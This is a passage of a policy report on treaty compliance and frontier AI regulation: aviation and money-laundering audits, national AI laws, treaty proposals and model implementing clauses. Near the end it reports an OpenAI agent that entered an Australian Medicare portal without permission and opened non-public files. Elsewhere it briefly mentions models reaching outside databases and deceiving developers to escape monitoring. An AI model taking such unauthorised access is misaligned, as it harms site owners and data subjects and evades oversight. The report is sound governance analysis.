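| Qualified technical staff | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Licensing and certification | 180 | 126 | 70% |
| Surveillance, including inspections | 120 | 42 | 35% |
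| Resolving safety problems | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Total | 800 | 490 | 61.25% |

Corvia scored 61 per cent overall, with over 90 per cent for its rules but far less for its inspections. Because every question counts equally, it could raise its overall score to 66 per cent by writing the missing guidance for its staff. Doubling its surveillance result would raise the score by almost exactly as much, but would be far more expensive and probably do more for passengers.

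The worldwide average was 69 per cent in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas were resolving safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out surveillance. Real countries thus tend to have a milder form of Corvia's problem.

A state's score can rise quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent in April 2026, after the authorities worked through a correction plan that ICAO had validated. But scores can become outdated. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records only 20 audit activities in 2025, and at that rate visiting all 187 states the programme has covered would take over nine years. ICAO may therefore limit how long an old result counts.

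ICAO can't ground an airline, but its findings influence governments that can. In 2015 auditors found that Thailand had not properly certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later lowered its own safety rating for the country. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its public warning in 2017. In the meantime, the restrictions also hurt airlines that operated safely.

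It is harder to show that better scores prevent accidents. *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (Masson, 2026) reports that in 2025 the average score improved and there were fewer accidents than the year before, but more people died. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can determine a year's death toll. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people.

### Separate grades for the law and its results

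The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. These include requiring banks to identify their customers.

FATF evaluators give each country two sets of grades. For each recommendation, they rate the law and other formal arrangements as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low for 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. If Corvia had a perfect law on estate agents but never inspected any agents, it could be rated compliant for the law and still receive a low effectiveness grade for supervision.

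The two sets of grades often differ. In a 2022 review of its own standards, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and arrangements, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries received the lowest grade (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). The evaluation round that began with Belgium and Malaysia puts more weight on results, according to the FATF (2025).

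Countries with serious weaknesses can be put on the "grey list", which means they have agreed to correct them by set dates. FATF's *grey list* (2026), from June, lists 22 countries and territories and what each still has to do. A country is removed only after a visit to check that its reforms have begun and will last. Four countries passed in October, leaving 18 on the list. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate "black list".

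Grey-listing, like a CITES suspension, takes effect through other countries' laws and companies. American banks must take it into account when they assess risk, but they don't have to make extra checks on every customer from a listed country, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. The FATF asks banks not to cut off whole groups of customers, but a bank with three clients in a listed country may find it cheaper to drop them than to investigate them.

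In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that discourage investors, so the true effect may be smaller. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing also made governments more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard.

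### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join. Chayes and Chayes usually attribute noncompliance to unclear rules, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They recommend clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help over sanctions, which are costly and which governments seldom use.

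Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state can gain more by breaking a deeper treaty, so stronger punishment is needed to deter it.

Suppose the solvent industry in a country called Brome would save $2 million a year if the government ignored a treaty. Other countries would detect this half of the time and then cut off trade worth $5 million to Brome. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so Brome complies. If a stricter treaty raised the savings to $20 million, the same threat would be far too small to deter Brome. Its compliance with the first treaty showed only that complying cost less than the expected loss of trade.

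Oman fits this argument better than the explanation based on capacity. It told CITES in 2020 that a draft law was awaiting approval, and sent an identical update in July 2023. It adopted the law in October 2024, nine months after the suspension began. Meanwhile, its aviation score rose from 60 per cent in 2020 to 96, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*, so its government could carry out complicated international rules when it gave them priority. But the CITES secretariat gave Oman more help in this period than it gave any other country, which may have improved the law.

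Mongolia seems to have responded to the threat of a trade suspension by doing as little as possible. CITES agreed to suspend trade with Mongolia in 2022 and considered doing so again in 2023, and each time Mongolia sent enough information to avoid the suspension. The secretariat concluded that the reports "only aimed at avoiding" it. A lack of capacity does not easily explain this, since Mongolia could produce a report whenever it needed one.

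Somalia and Djibouti are harder for Downs and his co-authors to explain. Both had been suspended for more than 20 years without passing an adequate law. Somalia has spent much of that time in civil war, which supports the Chayeses' emphasis on capacity. Djibouti may have little wildlife trade to lose, in which case the punishment was too small. The secretariat valued all legal trade in listed animals worldwide at only about $1.8 billion for 2016–2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*.

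The aviation results fit both theories, because a shortage of inspectors may reflect either poverty or a government that prefers to spend its money elsewhere. The FATF's record is more informative. Its standards are not legally binding, yet the threat of lost investment has pushed many governments to pass laws. The poor results in the least developed countries suggest that the same threat can't produce trained investigators. Pressure therefore seems to close adoption gaps better than enforcement gaps.

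The widest test of treaties' effects so far is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields mostly did not. Of the design choices examined, only enforcement mechanisms appeared able to make treaties on subjects such as the environment, human rights and security more effective.

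This supports Downs and his co-authors, but less strongly than it first appears, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Those treaties could perform better even if nobody used the penalties. Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes. That is closer to the Chayeses' view, and it should make governments cautious about treating a new statute as evidence of success.

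### Laws written for the score

Critics object that grading encourages governments to pass laws just to satisfy the graders. Even a draft can be enough. In 2008 CITES lifted its suspension of trade with Liberia after the country submitted draft legislation. Liberia still had no adequate law in 2016, when CITES suspended trade again, and by early 2025 it had not reported adopting one. If CITES had kept the first suspension in place until the law took effect, submitting a draft would not have ended it.

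Grading countries on results makes this kind of evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. The FATF has told Angola, Bolivia and Nepal, among others, to increase investigations and prosecutions for money laundering. An authority could meet that demand by opening many weak cases against minor offenders. Evaluators therefore have to judge whether the cases match the country's main risks, and two teams may judge differently. ICAO faces a similar problem. Ahead of new audit questions in August 2026, it has trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish between a procedure that merely exists and one that an authority uses.

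Outsiders can also test companies directly. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted an untraceable company. In 2012 they reported that 48 per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, although the FATF's standards called for it. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years. The experiment measured only how firms answered emails, but a government would have struggled to prepare for it.

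That result is also relevant to the complaint that punishment falls on weak states. The FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2016, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list. Haiti has been on the list since 2021, and all its deadlines have expired during a severe security crisis. Rich countries are also listed, including Kuwait and, until October 2026, Monaco. But a country with weak institutions is more likely to fail on many points at once and will usually need longer to get off the list.

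The FATF has begun to respond. In 2024 it decided to stop prioritizing the least developed countries as candidates for the list unless they pose a significant risk. In October 2026 it agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can start with the most useful reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Lower demands may be fairer to a country like Haiti, but launderers can move money to wherever supervision is weakest, so the FATF still has to help these countries reach the full standard.

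## The AI laws and commitments a treaty would start from

No treaty specifically on AI is in force. The first to open for signature, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has one ratification. Several governments have already passed AI laws, and some of the leading companies have signed voluntary commitments. Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would therefore start with national laws that differ from one another.

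### The Framework Convention's clause on companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply the convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, to AI that public authorities use or that companies run on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024).

For everything else that companies do with AI, Article 3 only obliges a party to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose. The party files a declaration saying whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

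The second option requires little. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) accepts that a party may not need new legislation and can use voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a government accused of doing nothing could cite it. If Arden, the imaginary country that never passed its solvent law, joined the convention, its ministers might argue that a code of conduct for AI companies was enough. Other parties would find it hard to prove them wrong, because the convention sets no numerical limit, such as a cap in tonnes.

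The clause was a compromise, because the United States and some other non-European negotiators had wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a party chose to include them. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also traces the treaty's handling of private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

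Other exclusions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it in its own laboratory could therefore fall largely outside the convention. The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

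The convention is stricter about national authorities. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". A ministry that acts as the national authority without any legal powers, as in Trinidad and Tobago under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would not meet that standard. Each party must also report on its measures within two years of joining.

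### One ratification, by the EU

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

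The EU's ratification counts as only one, although all 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union becomes a party, because EU law already covers most of the subject. The missing ratifications have to come from the other 20 signatories, 15 of which are Council of Europe members, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. If four of those 15 ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

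The convention would change little for EU companies. Under the decision, the EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, almost three months before the EU signed the convention. By the measure that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed, the convention is shallow for the EU because it requires very little that the EU would not have done anyway.

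The EU chose in its declaration to apply the convention's principles to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Norway chose the same option in one sentence that names no law. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and didn't specify any. The remaining signatories don't have to choose until they ratify.

### Five sets of rules compared

National and EU laws contain the detail that the convention lacks. Many apply to companies based on the computing power used to train a model, measured in operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

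California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York then passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. California's law also inspired a similar framework in Illinois (SB 315), according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to apply SB 53.

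| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act | China, 2023 measures on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | Any company supplying such a model in the EU; stricter duties normally start above 10^25 operations | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Develops a system with at least 10^26 operations that meets further criteria | Offers generative AI to the public in mainland China |
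| Main duties | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report the results | Prevent illegal content; for influential services, a security assessment and registration of the algorithm |
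| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No fixed number of days | Prompt report of illegal content |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required, but officials review services before launch |
| Authority | European Commission (AI Office) | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
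| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Set by other laws |
| In effect | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026; fines at least a year later | August 2023 |

A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million in the EU but $1 million in California for the same failure. The South Korean fine is small enough for a large company to ignore, although the ministry can also order the company to stop or correct a violation. China's measures refer to other laws for penalties and allow officials to suspend a service, and a suspension may worry a company more than a fine. Separate Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

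The Californian and New York laws share most of their definitions word for word, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian text, with the New York State Senate's bill shows. This benefits companies that operate in both states, but New York has also copied a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report. Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

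Ziosi notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If a model copied a hospital's records and nobody was hurt, its developer might have nothing to report under either law. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. A gap that this report acknowledges deserves attention, because the report aims to help the law succeed and one of its writers has since joined the state office that collects incident reports.

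New York's main penalty clause also has a gap. Any developer above 10^26 operations must report incidents, but the clause covers only those with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few customers might therefore face no fine under that clause for failing to report.

New York goes further than California by barring large developers from developing or running a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless they file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contacts. They must renew the statement every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the office does not decide whether a company may operate. But it gives the office a list of the companies it supervises, which many national authorities under other treaties have lacked, and the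 companies pay for the office's staff. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

### A training run between the thresholds

Suppose Kelso, an imaginary AI company with yearly revenue of $2 billion, trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do this in roughly three months. Kelso then sells access to the model in Paris, Los Angeles, New York and Seoul.

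The run is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Kelso must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Kelso may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

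Kelso has used 30 per cent of the computing power set as the threshold in the California and New York laws, so it has no duties under either. South Korea's safety duty does not apply either, but Kelso must still tell users there that they are dealing with AI. If Kelso launched the model in China, its duties would not depend on how much computing power it had used.

Kelso's position could change after the first run, because the American laws also count later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If Kelso used another 8 × 10^25 operations on later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and both state laws would apply in full. If Kelso had planned the extra training from the start, the laws might have applied from the first day, because they cover a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power.

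A company could also deliberately stop training just below a threshold, and better methods may let it build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. California's technology department must therefore advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The count of operations now comes from Kelso's own records, much as a state's figures on ozone-depleting substances come from its companies.

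### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to a model until it reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then, and it generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal work, provided that the work isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The notification is an exception, because a company may have to make it during training. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes some risk assessment during development, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

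A developer may use its most capable model for months before selling it, for example to write code or help train the next model. The model could damage computer systems or be stolen during that time.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the developer makes the assessments itself, so officials would depend on the developer's honesty.

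If Kelso kept its first model for its own research, the model would face little supervision under any of the five sets of rules. Its training run would be too small to fall under the rules in California, New York or South Korea. The EU would require a notification but little else, and China's measures cover only services for the public.

### Could state laws carry out an American treaty duty?

Congress has passed no law comparable to SB 53. Many of the leading developers are in the United States, so a treaty would depend heavily on whether California and New York could make up for the lack of a federal law.

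International law would allow this in principle, because other parties care about the result and not about which level of government achieves it. But the federal government could not guarantee the result, because the Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress may not order a state to legislate. If California repealed SB 53, the United States could be in breach of the treaty until Congress passed a law of its own. In *Medellín*, Texas similarly declined to do what the United States owed under international law. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

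The state laws would also give a treaty body little information. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and its yearly public report will contain only anonymous totals. New York's first report is due in 2028. Neither law requires a company to admit inspectors. The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in Nevada.

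California and New York can let companies follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report. This makes the state laws more useful as a draft for Congress than as a substitute for a federal statute.

A treaty could also allow the gap. Article 33 of the Framework Convention lets a federation reserve the right to take on only duties that fit its division of powers. Its central government must then inform its states of the provisions that fall under their powers and encourage them to act. The United States, which signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, could make that reservation. It would have a weak case for a similar one in a treaty on frontier developers, because Congress can already regulate companies that trade across state lines.

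### The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also promised to bring in an independent auditor and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the findings.

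The accord's promise of an outside audit goes beyond what any of the five sets of rules requires. But as National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could choose and pay its own auditor. The accord is not legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and contains no penalties. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

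The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents.

In Paris, developers committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage that the EU's rules largely do not cover. The signatories were more cautious about incidents. They recognised the value of classifying them in the same way, sharing information quickly and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

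The most ambitious sentence commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Treaties reach companies in a similar way, but many of the national authorities this sentence relies on do not exist. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to set standards. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and it is not a national authority. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and no federal authority sets binding safety standards for their models. Because an authority may also "recognize" a standard, a government could comply by approving one that the industry wrote.

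The declaration is not binding either, but state law could give some of these promises legal force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If OpenAI wrote its promise of outside evaluation into that framework, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first breach once the RAISE Act takes effect. OpenAI could still withdraw the promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

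## What a frontier AI treaty would have to require of national laws

Kelso, the imaginary AI company, had to notify the European Commission of a training run that gave it no duties in California or New York. A treaty on frontier AI would leave such differences in place unless it set minimum harmonised content, meaning provisions that every party's implementing law must contain. The published proposals differ greatly in what they would require of national legislatures.

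### The main proposals

Some proposals would have an international body check national regulators, much as ICAO's auditors do in aviation. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an International AI Organization certify states rather than companies. National authorities would apply common standards to the developers in their countries. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states AI chips. If certification depended on having these bans, a state that failed to enforce them against a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Penalties would then apply unless governments agreed to waive them, whereas governments usually have to agree before imposing any.

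Under Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal, an international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and a state without approved rules could not import advanced chips. National law might require developers to assess risks and get approval in advance, and data centres to report how customers use their chips.

Both schemes need a capable regulator in every country that hosts frontier developers. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model. This could start with a much shorter statute that would mainly set the limit, although someone would still have to find the companies that exceeded it. Miotti and Wasil also want an international consortium that could do advanced research safely and halt dangerous systems in an emergency.

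The strictest limits are in a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Kelso's run would be thirty times the upper limit. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. National law would therefore reach many universities and small companies. It would also have to forbid some research on better algorithms, a ban that could conflict with constitutional protection of free speech in the United States.

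The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would allow large training runs under supervision. For runs above a set amount of computing power, auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. National laws would have to give the institutes that power, because Britain's institute, for example, now tests models only by agreement.

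Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can set limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify and audit those limits. Their argument assumes national laws that require companies to keep the evidence and show it to the auditors.

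### Ten provisions for every implementing law

Any of these treaties would need national laws with much the same parts. For each part, the table gives a model clause in plain words, with illustrative numbers, and a failure under an older agreement as a reason to include it.

| Part | Model clause | Failure that argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | "Frontier model" and "frontier developer" have the meanings in the treaty's annex. The national authority adopts any change to the annex by regulation within 90 days. | Five years after Novichok nerve agents joined the chemical weapons schedules, 99 of 193 members had not updated their laws or had not reported doing so. |
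| Prohibition | Nobody may train or run a frontier model, or help anyone to do so, except as this law permits. | A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya at a time when Malaysia had no general export-control statute. |
| Registration and licence | A developer registers before a training run above the annex's lower threshold, and needs a licence above the higher one. | Ethiopia required consent for every use of a modified organism, and its agency could not process the applications. |
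| Records | A developer records its computing power, safety tests and internal use of models in the treaty's common format, and files a summary every three months. | Nearly a third of the states that send declarations to the OPCW use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. |
| Incident notice | A developer notifies the authority within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered a computer system without permission, escaped its controls or caused serious harm. The authority tells any affected country within 24 hours. | Of 28 parties to the Cartagena Protocol that learned of an illegal shipment, 23 had not published it in the treaty's database. |
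| Inspectors' access | A developer admits national inspectors, and international inspectors whom they escort. If it refuses, a court can issue a warrant because the treaty covers the site. | International inspectors visited European and Japanese chemical plants for about three years before the United States declared its own. |
| National authority | The authority can demand documents, employs technical staff and collects fees from developers to pay for them. | In 2014, 66 parties to the Cartagena Protocol lacked predictable funding to build the necessary skills. |
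| Penalties | The authority can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order it to stop training or using a model. | An Austrian court thought that national law set no penalty for counterfeits in transit, although an EU regulation banned them. |
| Confidentiality | Inspectors examine sensitive material only on the developer's premises. An official who leaks a trade secret commits an offence. | Congress barred chemical samples from leaving the United States for analysis, which limits the inspections that the treaty requires. |
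| Deadline | A state may ratify only once its implementing law is in force. | Resolution 1540 set no deadline. After 22 years, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export-control laws. |

The definitions would be the hardest part to keep current, because better training methods can quickly make a computing threshold outdated. The parties could lower the threshold at a meeting, but an American court might refuse to enforce the change, as one did with the Montreal Protocol's decisions on methyl bromide. Under the model clause, companies' duties change only when their national authority acts. If the authority misses the 90-day deadline, the companies stay under the old threshold and the country is in breach.

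The annex would also need a test of what models can do, but companies' own policies offer little to base one on. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

Deciding on licences takes expertise, but few companies can afford the largest training runs. An authority might therefore have only a handful of applications to assess each year, a more manageable task than the one Ethiopia set itself.

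The records should cover how much of its AI research a company has handed over to AI, because automated research could make models improve faster than regulators can revise their standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's plan for American federal law, proposes that developers file confidential figures on this every quarter and report any material change within four business days. A treaty could adopt the same timetable. If every country used the same format, the treaty body could notice when two similar companies reported very different figures.

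Inspectors' access will probably cause the most trouble in negotiations. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The model clause therefore lets national inspectors handle the most sensitive material. International inspectors could concentrate on the number of chips, their electricity use and the records of what they were running, and open the weights only if the host country agreed. This would protect secrets but leave the treaty body dependent on national inspectors for evidence about the model itself.

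Requiring a law before ratification would prevent delays like the American one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty would start later. Countries without frontier developers could pass a shorter law, as they can under the OPCW's kit. They would need the ban, penalties, an official who receives incident reports, and rules for data centres, because a developer can rent chips in a country where it has no staff.

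### The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

An incident from June 2026 shows how these provisions might work. An OpenAI agent collecting data on Australian public health got into three government websites, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, where the agent opened public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

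The dates below come from documents presented to the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister dated the access one day earlier, possibly because of the time difference.

| Date | What happened | Provision that might have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | Prohibition or licence, if either had led OpenAI to restrict the agent |
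| By 12 August, 54 days later | OpenAI had logged the access | Records, if the law also required the company to review them |
| 10 September, 29 days later | OpenAI emailed a public government inbox | Incident notice |
| About 36 hours later | Somebody saw the email | An authority with a contact on duty |
| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | The same contact, with instructions on whom to tell |

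The incident notice would have made the clearest difference. If the 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, would then have known about the access when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Instead, OpenAI formally informed the government about a week after they met.

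The wording of a reporting clause matters as much as its deadline. Under the Californian and New York laws, an intrusion that injures nobody may not count as a reportable incident. The EU's definition has a similar weakness, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That plainly covers a break-in at OpenAI, but it is less clear whether it covers an OpenAI agent breaking into someone else's website. The model clause avoids both problems by naming unauthorised access and requiring no injury. EconoTimes describes the OpenAI system as a research model, so a law that covers only products on the market might have missed it.

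OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that time. If the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, the company can even benefit from not looking for one. The records clause in the table therefore needs a further duty, such as checking the logs of any agent with internet access at least once a week. If OpenAI had found the intrusion in a weekly check and reported it within 72 hours, Australia could have known about it by the end of June.

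Australia could pass much of this alone, but an Australian authority would find it hard to inspect logs in San Francisco or collect a fine from a company with few assets in Australia. With a treaty, American law would require OpenAI to notify an American authority, which would have to inform the Australian government within a day.

Companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them, the article adds. HeadTopics reports that the access broke no current Australian law and that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI's chief strategy officer has apologised and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI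 outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including an AI regulator. The government expects to protect companies that report incidents promptly from some penalties, which would reduce their incentive to stay quiet. But the review recommends only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound reporting duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

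### Can a treaty rely on national laws?

A treaty that works through national laws can control frontier developers only if states alone can coerce companies, governments can write and enforce adequate laws, and other countries notice failures in time.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026). No existing treaty body could have done that. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart's paper, cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less stable and less accountable than a statute. Other countries would have little reason to rely on regulation of this kind.

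States can also give an international body the power to coerce companies, as they did when the Euratom Treaty let European Commission inspectors into nuclear plants. Direct international regulation has advantages for frontier AI. One team of experts could supervise the few companies that build it, nobody would need to compare dozens of statutes, and a company would gain nothing by moving to another member country.

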